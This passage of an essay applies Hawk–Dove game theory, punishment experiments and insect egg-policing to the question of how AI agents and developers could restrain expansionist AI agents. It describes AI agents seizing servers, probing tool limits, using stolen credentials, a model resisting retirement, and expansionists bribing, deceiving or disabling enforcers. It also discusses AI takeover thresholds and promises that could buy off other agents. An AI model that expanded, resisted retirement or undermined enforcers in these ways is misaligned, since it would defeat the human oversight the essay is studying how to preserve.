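They then wrote an article together that used a more elaborate game. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury. Besides Hawk and Retaliator, they included three other strategies. Mouse never attacks and flees when attacked. Bully attacks peaceful opponents but backs down if they fight back. Prober-Retaliator usually acts like Retaliator but occasionally attacks without provocation, and continues only if the opponent does not resist.

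Hawk was not stable, since in a population of Hawks a Mouse averages 19.5 points and a Hawk averages −19.5. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator stable, though they noted that Mouse does equally well in a population of Retaliators. To be stable under their definition, a Retaliator would then have to do better against a Mouse than another Mouse does. Both score 29.0, so Retaliator does not meet the definition. J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves published a correction to the article in 1975.

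The flaw matters because Mice can accumulate unnoticed and let other strategies in. The published payoffs imply that Hawks can invade a population of Retaliators once Mice exceed about 48% of it, Bullies can at about 25%, and Prober-Retaliators can at only 7%. An agent that occasionally tests a boundary and stops when challenged is therefore far harder to keep out than one that attacks everyone. OpenAI saw something similar when a training run reinforced its agents' habit of probing the limits of their tools.

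Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, followed the whole population over time instead of testing one newcomer at a time. They found that Mice can drift into a population of Retaliators until there are enough of them for aggressive types to invade. The population may then return to Retaliators, and the cycle can begin again. The exception was a prize worth less than the time that two patient contestants waste over it. In that case, the population settled permanently into a mixture of Retaliators and Bullies, which take whatever nobody defends. With the numbers they used for this case, Bullies made up a third of the population.

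The mathematician E. C. Zeeman published his own analysis of the dynamics in 1981. He left out Prober-Retaliator and found that Retaliator was the best strategy but attracted the population only weakly, because tiny changes to the payoffs could alter the outcome. Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* explains that a version of the model that withstands such changes makes Retaliator properly stable but also creates a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies.

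A small change to the simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose that when a Retaliator meets a Dove, the Retaliator earns 1.1 and the Dove 0.9. Doves now lose ground when there are no Hawks, and the drift stops. But in a population of half Hawks and half Doves, a Retaliator earns only 0.05, while Hawks and Doves earn 0.5, so that population is stable too. The outcome therefore depends on the initial mix of strategies. A small, steady reward for being ready to fight back could preserve restraint among AI agents, but it would not restore it after expansionist agents had become common.

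*Shifts in evolutionary balance* warns that mistakes can also change the outcome. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) examines agents that sometimes carry out a different strategy from the one they intended. In its example, Hawk is the stable strategy if competence is below a third of its maximum. Above that level, Retaliators and Doves can compete with Hawks, and occasional errors even remove the fragility that Zeeman found. The one-third figure depends on the payoffs and on which mistakes agents make, but retaliation is clearly a poor defence when agents often fail to carry it out correctly.

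Maynard Smith and Price described two situations that favour Hawks. In the first, each dangerous blow has a 90% chance of causing serious injury instead of 10%, so whoever strikes first usually wins. An AI agent that can disable its opponents before they respond would be in this situation. In the second, retreating unhurt is as bad as being injured, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life. A model whose developer is about to retire it is in a similar situation, if the model cares about what happens afterwards.

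### Punishing on behalf of others

A Retaliator defending itself against a Hawk fights for a prize it may keep, and loses 1 point on average when V = 2 and C = 4. A bystander that fought the same Hawk on a victim's behalf would run the same risk of injury with no prize to win, and would lose 2 points on average. Policing is therefore harder for selection to sustain than self-defence, though agents too weak to defend themselves depend on it.

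Suppose an expansionist agent takes 1 unit a month from each of ten others, and driving it off for a month uses up 4 units. The ten together would save 10 units, but an agent that acted alone would lose 4 units to save 1. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to act, which is called second-order free-riding. Selection makes it hard to remove, because free-riders do slightly better than punishers.

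Agents could also punish the free-riders, but this too leaves the punisher worse off. An agent could therefore punish expansionists and still leave others to punish the free-riders. This would be third-order free-riding, and punishing it would raise the same problem again. Theorists have proposed four main solutions.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) models "moralistic" agents, which punish anyone who breaks a norm and count failing to punish as breaking it. If nearly everyone follows this rule and the punishment is severe enough, no one gains by breaking the norm.

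An example with invented numbers shows why the rule is stable once established but can't spread from a single agent. Each of ten agents has a duty that reduces its payoff by 1. Agents that follow the rule do their duty and punish every shirker, which takes 0.5 from the shirker and 0.2 from the punisher. If nine agents follow the rule, the tenth saves 1 by shirking but loses 4.5 to punishment. If only one follows it, each shirker still comes out 0.5 ahead, while the lone follower loses 1 by doing its duty and 1.8 by punishing the other nine.

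Boyd and Richerson showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group, which is why their paper's title includes the words "or anything else". The calculation does not depend on what the duty is for, so the same penalties would support a rule that every agent must help contain expansionists or a rule that every agent must hand over some of its computing power to the strongest. Evidence that AI agents reliably punish one another would therefore not be enough to show that they were restraining expansion. We would also need to know which norm they were enforcing.

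They described another route, in which one agent gains more from cooperation than it would lose by forcing everyone else to cooperate. Punishers and free-riders can then coexist, because the punishers gain overall despite being exploited. In the earlier example, if giving up 4 once kept the expansionist away for a year, one victim could save itself 12 by acting alone. Punishing alone is most likely where one agent or company has much more to lose than the rest.

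### Selection between groups

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson rely on competition between groups. Groups with more cooperators tend to win conflicts, and the winners' habits replace the losers'. Biologists usually doubt such explanations because free-riders normally spread within a group faster than groups replace one another. Maynard Smith and Price also wanted to avoid explanations based on group competition.

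Boyd and colleagues point out that an agent that contributes to its group loses something every time, however many others contribute, while a punisher loses something only when there is someone to punish. If a punisher loses 0.2 for each offender it punishes, facing five offenders a month leaves it 1 a month worse off than a free-rider. With one offender every hundred months, the difference is 0.002 a month. Where offences are already rare, quite weak competition between groups can offset this disadvantage. In their simulations, competition between groups sustained cooperation in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

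The argument requires groups to stay different. If agents move between them too often, free-riders spread everywhere and the groups become alike. The nearest equivalent among AI agents may be the fleets that different companies run. A company whose agents report and block each other's overreach might lose less to it and win customers. But companies copy each other's software, use the same few models and hire each other's engineers, which makes their fleets more alike. Competition may also reward a company whose fleet takes resources from outsiders, since that fleet could outgrow a more restrained one.

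### Waiting until enough others are willing

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) addresses how punishment can become established when punishers are rare. In its model, punishers first signal that they are willing to act, and they punish only if enough others signal too, so a rare punisher doesn't have to punish alone.

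They also assume that each participant loses less when agents punish together. If one agent would lose 12 units by expelling an intruder alone, four might lose only 1 each, because the intruder gives up sooner against greater numbers. Punishers who wait for enough partners therefore risk less and lose less. For this habit to spread when it is rare, punishers must also meet each other somewhat more often than they would by chance. Copies of the same AI model working side by side would easily satisfy this condition.

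Signaling must use up some of the sender's resources or be open to checking, or free-riders could promise to help and then stay away. Software agents may be able to make more easily checked promises than animals and people, since they could show others the code that commits them to act. But waiting for signals takes time and gives an expansionist a chance to prevent punishment. If punishment requires five signals, the expansionist only has to bribe, deceive or disable enough agents to keep the number at four.

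### Paying in advance

Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and colleagues (2010) studied pooled punishment in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons*. Agents pay into a fund before anyone does anything wrong, and the fund pays for punishing offenders, much as taxes pay for a police force.

A punishment fund addresses the drift that undermines Retaliators. In a peaceful population, nobody can distinguish a Retaliator from a Dove, or an agent that would punish from one that would not. The fund makes the difference visible, because each agent either has paid its fee or hasn't. It can punish those who haven't paid even when there are no other offenders. Without that penalty, non-payers would do better than payers and the fund would disappear.

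The drawback is that agents keep paying even when no one offends. If ten agents each pay 0.5 a month, a year without offences costs them 60 in total, whereas punishers who act individually would have spent nothing. Sigmund and colleagues found a trade-off between efficiency and stability. Their solution also depends on agents being free to stay out of the joint venture and earn a modest, safe income instead. If cheating ruins the venture, agents leave it, and a small group of payers can then start again. It is harder to see how agents could avoid an expansionist if they all depend on the same networks and data centres.

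### When winning makes an expansionist stronger

All these results treat each contest as separate, so a Hawk that has won ten contests is no more likely to win the next than a Hawk that has never fought. This assumption fails for expansionist AI agents, because they can use seized servers in the next attack.

Let q be a Hawk's chance of beating a Retaliator, with the loser still paying C. A rare Hawk then does worse than the residents when

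r > V / [2(1 − q)(V + C)].

If q is a half, this is the original threshold. Now suppose every agent starts with strength 1, a Hawk gains 1 with each victory, and a Hawk of strength n beats a Retaliator with probability n/(n + 1). With V = 2 and C = 4, the threshold rises quickly as n grows.

| Victories so far | Hawk's strength | Chance of beating a Retaliator | Retaliators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
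| 0 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 83% | 100% |

After four victories, a Hawk does at least as well as the residents even if every other agent is a Retaliator. If a single defeat eliminates a Hawk, it has a 20% chance of reaching four victories in a population of Retaliators, and about a 49% chance if half the population are Doves and half are Retaliators. In the standard game, Hawks die out in that mixed population because it has comfortably more Retaliators than are needed to eliminate them.

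An average hides this danger because a single Hawk that wins its first few contests is enough to create it, even if most Hawks fail and Hawks as a type do badly for a long time. With ten independent attempts against a population of Retaliators, the chance that at least one Hawk reaches a strength of 5 is about 89%.

Biologists have relaxed the assumption of equal strength. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let fighting ability evolve together with strategy, which changes both the odds of winning and the harm from losing. But ability in their model is inherited, and an animal does not gain more of it by winning.

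Expansionists may also multiply faster for reasons unrelated to fighting. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, note that the replicator equation is still the most widely used in the field after half a century. In its usual form, a type grows according to its payoffs from meeting other types. If Hawks also have a separate growth advantage g, measured in the same units as the payoffs, the threshold rises to (V + 2g)/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 4, an advantage of 0.5 raises it from 33% to 50%. If g reaches 2, half the cost of injury, no number of Retaliators can stop Hawks from spreading.

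Punishers can offset an expansionist's growing strength by fighting together. If punishers with combined strength k oppose a Hawk of strength n, and the Hawk's chance of winning is n/(n + k), the share of contests that must meet resistance is (n + k)/(6k). This share is a third when k equals n. To keep it there as the expansionist grows, the defenders must grow stronger at the same rate or send more of their members to each fight.

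A fixed rule for coordinated punishment would not achieve this. Five willing agents are evenly matched with a Hawk of strength 5, but they would beat one of strength 20 only a fifth of the time. The required number of signals would have to rise with the intruder's strength, so somebody would have to measure that strength first. A pooled fund has its resources ready before an attack, but its members would have to keep raising their fees even after years without one. Selection between groups is probably too slow. It works by replacing groups that have lost, and an expansionist that gains strength from every loser could become unbeatable before a better-policed group could replace the losers.

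## Who pays for punishment in human and animal groups

Evolutionary models show how a habit of punishing might last, but they don't identify which member of a real group will do the punishing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson suggested that a member has reason to provide a shared benefit alone if its stake is large enough that it would still gain, even though the others enjoy the benefit for free. If every stake is small, nobody has reason to act, and large groups tend to get too little of what all their members want. In the earlier example, ten agents each lost 1 unit a month to an expansionist, and none had reason to use up 4 units driving it off alone.

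### When anyone could act

People may also wait for someone else to act even when each would gain by acting alone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. Each person would act if they were sure that nobody else would, but would prefer that someone else did.

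If they all reason alike and choose independently, each holds back with a probability q that makes acting and waiting equally good. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless the other n − 1 all hold back too, so on average it yields b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). The two are equal when qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the chance that nobody acts is then

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of what each person gains.

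| Possible enforcers | Chance that any given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Extra enforcers therefore make a response less likely, but the chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b. With very many enforcers and c/b at 0.2, an offender faces an 80% chance of punishment. If punishment takes back the gain, a further penalty of more than a quarter of the gain deters the offender. If c/b is 0.8, the further penalty must be more than four times the gain.

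The table assumes that each person's stake stays the same as the group grows. If a fixed amount of damage is spread over more victims, Olson's problem adds to Diekmann's. If the damage totals 100 units and anyone who acts loses 20, the chance that nobody acts is 16% with two victims, 46% with three and 74% with four. With five, nobody gains by acting.

*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on who punishes norm breakers. When punishing cost every member the same, members were less inclined to do it in larger groups. When it cost one member less, the group tacitly left the job to that member. A developer that can shut down its own agent with one command is in a similar position, and others may rely on it to act even when it has commercial reasons to wait.

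*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes a similar game in which one member of a group of four could steal half of what each of the other three had. Any victim could pay to reverse the theft. In the first 15 rounds, a thief whose theft was reversed lost only the loot, so stealing carried no financial risk. From round 16, the thief also paid a penalty. By Diekmann's formula, if reclaiming costs a fifth of each victim's loss, there is a 9% chance that no victim pays, and a penalty of just over a tenth of the loot makes theft unprofitable.

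### People who punish free-riders

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the public goods game. In the version used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens and can keep them or put them into a project. Each token in the project earns every member 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, each member ends up with 32 tokens rather than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed, but a member gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in.

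The 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The first two points cost the punisher a token each, and further points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

Many participants punished others, although people who cared only about their own money never would. In groups whose membership changed every round, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In fixed groups, they were 7.5 and 17.0. By the last round in fixed groups, 82.5% of participants contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53% contributed nothing when it wasn't. Fixed-group members who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on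 average, losing about two-thirds of their earnings for that round.

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it, this time among people who never met the same person twice. They proposed that people punished out of anger at free-riders. Anger can make people punish when they would wait if they were calculating, but an AI agent may not have anything that works the same way.

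Higher contributions may not leave a group better off, because both the punishers and their targets lose tokens. In this game, a member's average earnings before punishment are 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so raising contributions from 3.7 to 11.5 adds 4.7 tokens per member in each round. If a punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, as in many later experiments, punishment cancels this gain when members assign an average of slightly more than one point each per round.

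### People who punish contributors

Some people punish those who help the group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups were fixed, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. They found antisocial punishment in every city, and in some cities students punished generous contributors as harshly as free-riders.

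| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. Contributions did not change significantly in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had much lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90).

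Some students seem to have punished contributors out of revenge. Students who lost tokens to punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but contributors were the most likely to have done it. Other students may have wanted to come out ahead of everyone else, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment works better alongside effective courts and police than as a replacement for them. A sample of sixteen groups of students is enough to show that the early results from Zurich do not hold everywhere, but not to establish what caused the differences between countries. This evidence gives the least support to informal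 punishment without legal backing, which is what people are relying on when they hope that AI developers will police one another before there is any law.

### Retaliation and the earnings of punishers

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let people find out who had punished them and retaliate. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

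The detailed results in his early draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), are less clear-cut. In groups whose members changed every round, participants punished on 136 of 1,080 possible occasions, and the target retaliated a quarter of the time. Average contributions appear to have risen by about 40%, from 3.6 tokens without punishment to 5.0 with both punishment and retaliation. The draft gives the second figure as 3.8, an increase of 5%, but this looks like a mistake because the three sessions had the same number of participants and averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8. In a control session without retaliation, punishment raised contributions by 51%.

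The final round provides stronger evidence that retaliation does harm, because contributions had fallen to 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in the control session. But the control session had only 12 participants, and they had also contributed more than the others when nobody could punish. In experiments that let members talk to each other, contributions and earnings are higher whether or not retaliation is possible, which is encouraging for AI agents that can exchange messages.

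Even without a feud, people who punish may end up poorer than people who don't. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 participants play repeatedly in pairs. In each round, a player could pay 1 unit to give the other 2 (or 3, in some sessions), or take 1 unit from the other. In half of the sessions, a player could instead pay 1 to make the other lose 4. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

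The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% when cooperation gave the partner 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly. The people who earned most punished least, and in one version the top five never punished. When a partner took from them, high earners usually took in return, while low earners tended to pay to punish the partner.

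Taking in return works well in pairs because it affects only the offender. In the public goods game, a member who stops contributing in protest hurts everybody, so paying to punish one person may be the only way to single out the culprit. Companies that deal with AI agents can often single one out cheaply by refusing its requests or closing its account. That is closer to what the high earners did, which suggests that enforcers should try exclusion before anything more expensive.

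The number of rounds also affects whether punishment is worthwhile. Once free-riders have learned to contribute, a group can benefit from their contributions with little further punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who ran games of 30 rounds, note that in evolutionary models peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when people can punish in many ways, including by retaliating.

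### Recent evidence

The best recent evidence that punishment sustains cooperation comes from outside the laboratory. Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026), in *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, studied small loans that a group of borrowers must repay together, so that one person's default falls on the rest. These borrowers had much more at stake than students playing for tokens in an experiment. Across 73 published estimates, measures of punishment had the strongest positive association with repayment, while measures of kinship, reciprocity and choice of partner gave mixed results. However, the estimates varied greatly between studies, and groups that punish defaulters may differ in other ways that help them repay.

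Paying people to punish can reduce cooperation, even if it stops them from leaving punishment to others. In four experiments reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), 3,099 participants made 12,395 decisions about whether to split $20 evenly with someone else. They were significantly less likely to do so when a third person stood to profit from punishing them. Payment seems to weaken the message that the offender did something wrong, because the punisher may just want the money. A bounty for reporting AI agents could have this effect on the people who run them, especially if it also rewards false reports.

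Larger groups also have more offenders. In pilot tests for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), most groups of five had no free-rider, while groups of ten nearly always had some. The experiment therefore used groups of ten to study punishment that deters only if several members join in. A pooled punishment fund makes it cheaper to deal with second-order free-riders, who contribute but don't help to punish, because a single tax can pay for fining them, as in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*.

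### Foragers who restrain would-be dominators

Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, are the best-known human example of groups that restrain their strongest members without a police force. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that many small societies are equal because their members actively keep them that way. When someone tries to dominate, the others join together and dominate that person instead. They usually begin with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to ignore the person's orders, move away, expel the person or, in extreme cases, kill them.

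The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a collective killing among the !Kung of southern Africa. A community ambushed a man who had killed several people, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears and so shared responsibility for his death. This would have made it hard for his relatives to single out anyone for revenge.

Boehm's evidence has several weaknesses. It comes from ethnographers who mostly did not set out to measure how groups restrain bullies, and who often relied on stories about events they hadn't seen. A successful revolt makes a memorable story, so the written record may leave out many bullies who got their way. In many of these societies, equality applied mainly to adult men. Some foragers, such as those on the northwest coast of North America, had hereditary nobles and slaves.

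Foragers may also stay equal without much punishment. People who own little and move often can leave an overbearing neighbour, and nobody can accumulate much where food doesn't keep. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in a 2012 review of punishment experiments that there is little evidence that people in small societies sacrifice much to punish others. They mostly use gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which require little sacrifice. This is compatible with Boehm's account of how groups restrain bullies, but it suggests that groups succeed partly because they seldom need punishments that require more.

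### Insects that destroy each other's eggs

Policing has been measured better in insects. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. In *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies* (2006), Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species whose workers destroyed each other's eggs more effectively. In honeybee colonies with a queen, at most about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries.

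Selection produces this restraint without any bee having to foresee that her eggs will disappear. Laying takes effort that a worker could spend helping the queen's offspring, so it is a losing strategy when the eggs rarely survive. The comparison covers only ten species and can't rule out other causes. But workers held back from laying more in species whose colony members were less closely related, which is the opposite of what family ties alone would produce.

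Family ties do help explain why honeybees police. A worker shares, on average, a quarter of her genes by recent descent with one of the queen's sons, and half with her own. If the queen mated with k males that fathered equal numbers of workers, the figure for another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4k).

If all the workers in a honeybee colony have the same father, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8, compared with 1/4 for a son of the queen, so she would do better to let the other worker's egg live. With ten fathers, her average relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15, and destroying one of their eggs in favour of one of the queen's helps to spread her own genes. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so policing benefits the worker that does it. She also loses little by it, since she gets to eat the egg.

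An enforcer need not want to hold back itself. Each worker in an insect colony would do best if her own eggs survived and everyone else's did not. The colony stays restrained only because so many others check on each worker. AI agents that policed their rivals could likewise want to expand while stopping others from doing so.

Honeybee policing can also fail. Workers of the Cape honeybee can lay eggs that develop into females almost identical to themselves, and Stephen Martin and colleagues reported in 2002 that bees of another African subspecies fail to remove these eggs. After South African beekeepers moved Cape bees north in about 1990, the descendants of a single worker spread through commercial hives and destroyed many colonies. The hosts still policed their own workers, which left the Cape lineage with little competition and plenty of food.

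### Which conditions hold for AI

Human foragers and bees can police each other because doing so takes little effort, many can act against one, the offence is easy to recognise, and the offender can rarely retaliate. AI developers and agents only partly meet these conditions.

Punishment takes little effort for a developer that only has to revoke an agent's credentials, or for a company that refuses an agent's requests. A developer gives up much more when it has to stop training its best models, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Outsiders need much more time and access just to find out what happened, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

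AI agents that police others could easily outnumber a single offender, but there can also be many offenders, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so if they police each other, few can share the work, and any of them may have a commercial reason not to take part. But it is easier to notice who is shirking in a small group.

How clear an offence is depends largely on how precise the agent's limits are. Using another company's credentials without permission is about as clear as an offence can be. But OpenAI's agents were taking a test that required them to attack software, so the staff who saw the June alert may have found it harder to tell an intrusion from the assigned work. A written list of permitted targets would help people and other agents tell the difference.

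Protecting enforcers from retaliation may be the hardest condition to meet. A worker's egg can't defend itself, and anonymity protected participants in the early punishment experiments. But an AI agent with stolen credentials could disable whatever reported it, and a developer can withhold access from outsiders who publish embarrassing findings, as the Hugging Face investigators feared. Confidential reporting would protect enforcers, but if nobody could check the reports, it would also protect rivals who made false ones.

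Developers are therefore usually the enforcers with the lowest costs and the best protection, at least while an agent is on their own machines. But they may have too little at stake to act. Suppose an agent's break-ins cost other companies 100 and its developer 5, and shutting it down would cost the developer 20. The developer loses less by leaving it running. If the law made the developer pay more than 15% of the other companies' losses, it would lose less by shutting the agent down, even without help.

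## Whether agents with satiable goals have reason to police others

If developers have too little at stake to police their own agents, other AI agents might have to do some of the policing. Agents with satiable goals seem like good candidates because they have no use for an expansionist agent's resources and may have some of their own to spare.

It is unclear whether any existing AI system has satiable goals. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a plausible example, an AI that wants a high score for its work, which its developer could easily award. The essay also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked what it wanted, mostly denied having lasting preferences of its own. The argument that satisfied agents would police others therefore relies on reasoning about hypothetical agents.

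### Spending a surplus

Suppose an agent needs 10 units of resources for its goal and holds 14. If it spends 3 units on policing, it has 11 left and loses nothing it values. If it spends 5, it has 9 left and can't meet its goal.

Whether policing is worthwhile also depends on how serious the threat is and how far the agent can reduce it. Let p be the chance that an expansionist will push the agent below 10 units if it does nothing, and p′ the chance if it polices. Suppose the expansionist would take everything, and that 9 units are worth nine-tenths as much to the agent as 10. Spending 3 units is then worthwhile whenever p′ is lower than p. Spending 5 is worthwhile only when

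0.9 × (1 − p′) > 1 − p.

The table shows how far policing must reduce the threat to be worthwhile if p is 30%. The second agent also holds 14 units but values every unit equally.

| Agent | If it spends 3 units | If it spends 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Needs only 10 units | any reduction is enough | to below 22% |
| Values every unit equally | to below 11% | no reduction is enough |

If p is under 10%, the satiable agent should not spend 5 units even to remove the threat completely, because it would certainly lose a tenth of its goal. If it needs all 10 units to achieve anything, spending 5 guarantees failure.

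Agents with a surplus also have less reason to free-ride. An agent usually leaves policing to others to save resources, but saving 3 units is worth nothing to an agent with 4 to spare. However, its reason to police may also be weak, so a small risk can change its decision. If policing carries a 2% chance of fatal retaliation, the agent benefits only when its participation reduces the threat from 30% to below about 28.6%, and one member of a large coalition may not make that much difference.

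The surplus isn't entirely spare either, because it protects the agent against accidents. With 14 units the agent could lose 2 in a server failure and still have enough, but with 11 it could not. If the chance of such a failure is 5%, using 3 units for policing is worthwhile only if it reduces the threat from 30% to below about 29.6%. For an agent that needs all 10 units to achieve anything, the threat must fall below about 26.3%.

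### Lasting goals and short ones

An agent with a long-lasting goal has more to fear from expansionists. If there is a 2% chance each year that an expansionist will push it below 10 units, the chance is 64% over 50 years but only about 0.17% over a month.

An agent that will finish its work this month has almost no selfish reason to police others, because it will be gone before the harm from another agent's expansion arrives. Carlsmith's framework implies that shortening an agent's horizon makes it less likely to expand but also less likely to care if another agent does.

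An agent whose only goal is its assigned task may give policing no weight. For example, an agent that has to repair a program by noon might notice another agent copying passwords from the same server. Unless the theft interferes with the repair, stopping to report it only uses up time.

When policing doesn't set back an agent's main goal, its weaker goals may determine what it does. Redwood Research warns about an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once its developer has satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones largely determine its behaviour, though it would still be unusually afraid of getting caught. An agent with a slight wish to help people might spend its 4 spare units on policing, while one with a slight wish for power might spend them on growing. Satisfied agents might also make less effort, which would be a serious problem if they were relied on to police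 others.

### Buying off a satisfied agent

An expansionist can't tempt an agent that already has 14 units by offering it 20 more, but it can offer a guarantee that the agent will always keep 10. Suppose that policing would leave the agent with an 80% chance of keeping its 10 units. The agent should accept the guarantee instead of policing if it is more than 80% sure that the expansionist will honour it.

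The expansionist's guarantee is most believable while the agent still has allies, which is when the agent needs it least. Suppose the expansionist would use up 15 of its own units to take the agent's 10 while those allies remain, but only 1 after they are gone. If it values every unit, it will keep its promise at first and break it later. By then the agent can do nothing about it, and by standing aside, the agent will have helped to remove the allies that protected it.

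In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein find the same flaw in an agreement between people and AIs not to destroy each other. If one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue.

Some expansionists would still have a reason to keep the promise. One that has bought off 20 agents might not want to alarm the other 19 by robbing one of them, at least while it still needs some of them. It might also spare an agent that does useful work. If the agent uses 10 units and produces something worth 12 units to the expansionist, robbing it would be wasteful, unless a copy of the expansionist could do the same work with 5. An expansionist with a satiable goal might stop before it needed the agent's units.

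An agent may also accept a poor guarantee because resisting looks hopeless, which is known as bandwagoning for safety. If an expansionist is so strong that policing it would leave the agent only a 15% chance of keeping its 10 units, the agent does better to accept a promise that it thinks has a 20% chance of being kept. Even a guarantee that isn't credible can therefore break up a coalition, especially one that forms late.

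People can make a competing offer. Redwood Research proposes that developers give AIs things they want that are cheap to provide, as long as nobody catches the AIs undermining the developers' control. In its main example, the AI values what it receives at 99% of the best it could hope for from such things. It will then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developer will keep providing them. That threshold is about 89% if the AI is 90% confident and just under 50% if it is 50% confident.

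The same payments would make it harder for adversaries to win the AI over, because an AI that already has what it wants has less reason to listen to them. But developers have a credibility problem too, because they influence an AI's beliefs so much that it may suspect them of planting the evidence that they keep their promises. A satisfied agent will tend to side with whoever offers the more believable guarantee, and developers who routinely broke small promises would lose that advantage.

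### Rights that give AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They argue that AIs without rights gain nothing by following rules, whereas courts could fine an AI that owned property or bar it from certain business. A court can also enforce an ordinary contract, such as one that trades computing power for medical research, because both sides still exist after one breaks it. As small deals accumulate, both sides have more to lose from a war.

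The argument for letting AIs sue is about keeping peace between AIs and people, but the right to sue could also help AIs police one another. If fighting an intruder uses up 5 units of resources and suing it uses up 3, an agent that holds 14 can enforce its rights by suing and still have enough to meet its goal. It also gets help from courts and police, and that help doesn't depend on the agent's own strength.

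The prospect of ever-growing wealth from trade, which is central to Salib and Goldstein's case, means little to a satisfied agent. An agent that needs only 10 units and already holds 14 gains nothing from another profitable contract. It should value the legal order mainly for protecting what it has, so it might support a police force only if doing so took few of its resources.

Salib and Goldstein also accept that cooperation fails if an AI is so powerful that it could defeat people at almost no risk and would gain nothing from trading with them. They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position. Even so, a court that can't enforce its rulings against the expansionist can't protect the 10-unit agent either, so the legal route works only if enforcement starts before the expansionist becomes too powerful for the court.

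### When defence becomes expansion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that satisfied agents would stay satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI will want everything it can get if it has even one unmet desire among many, one goal it can never be certain of having achieved, or one thing it wants to protect forever. An AI that wanted only to paint a car red could go on building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

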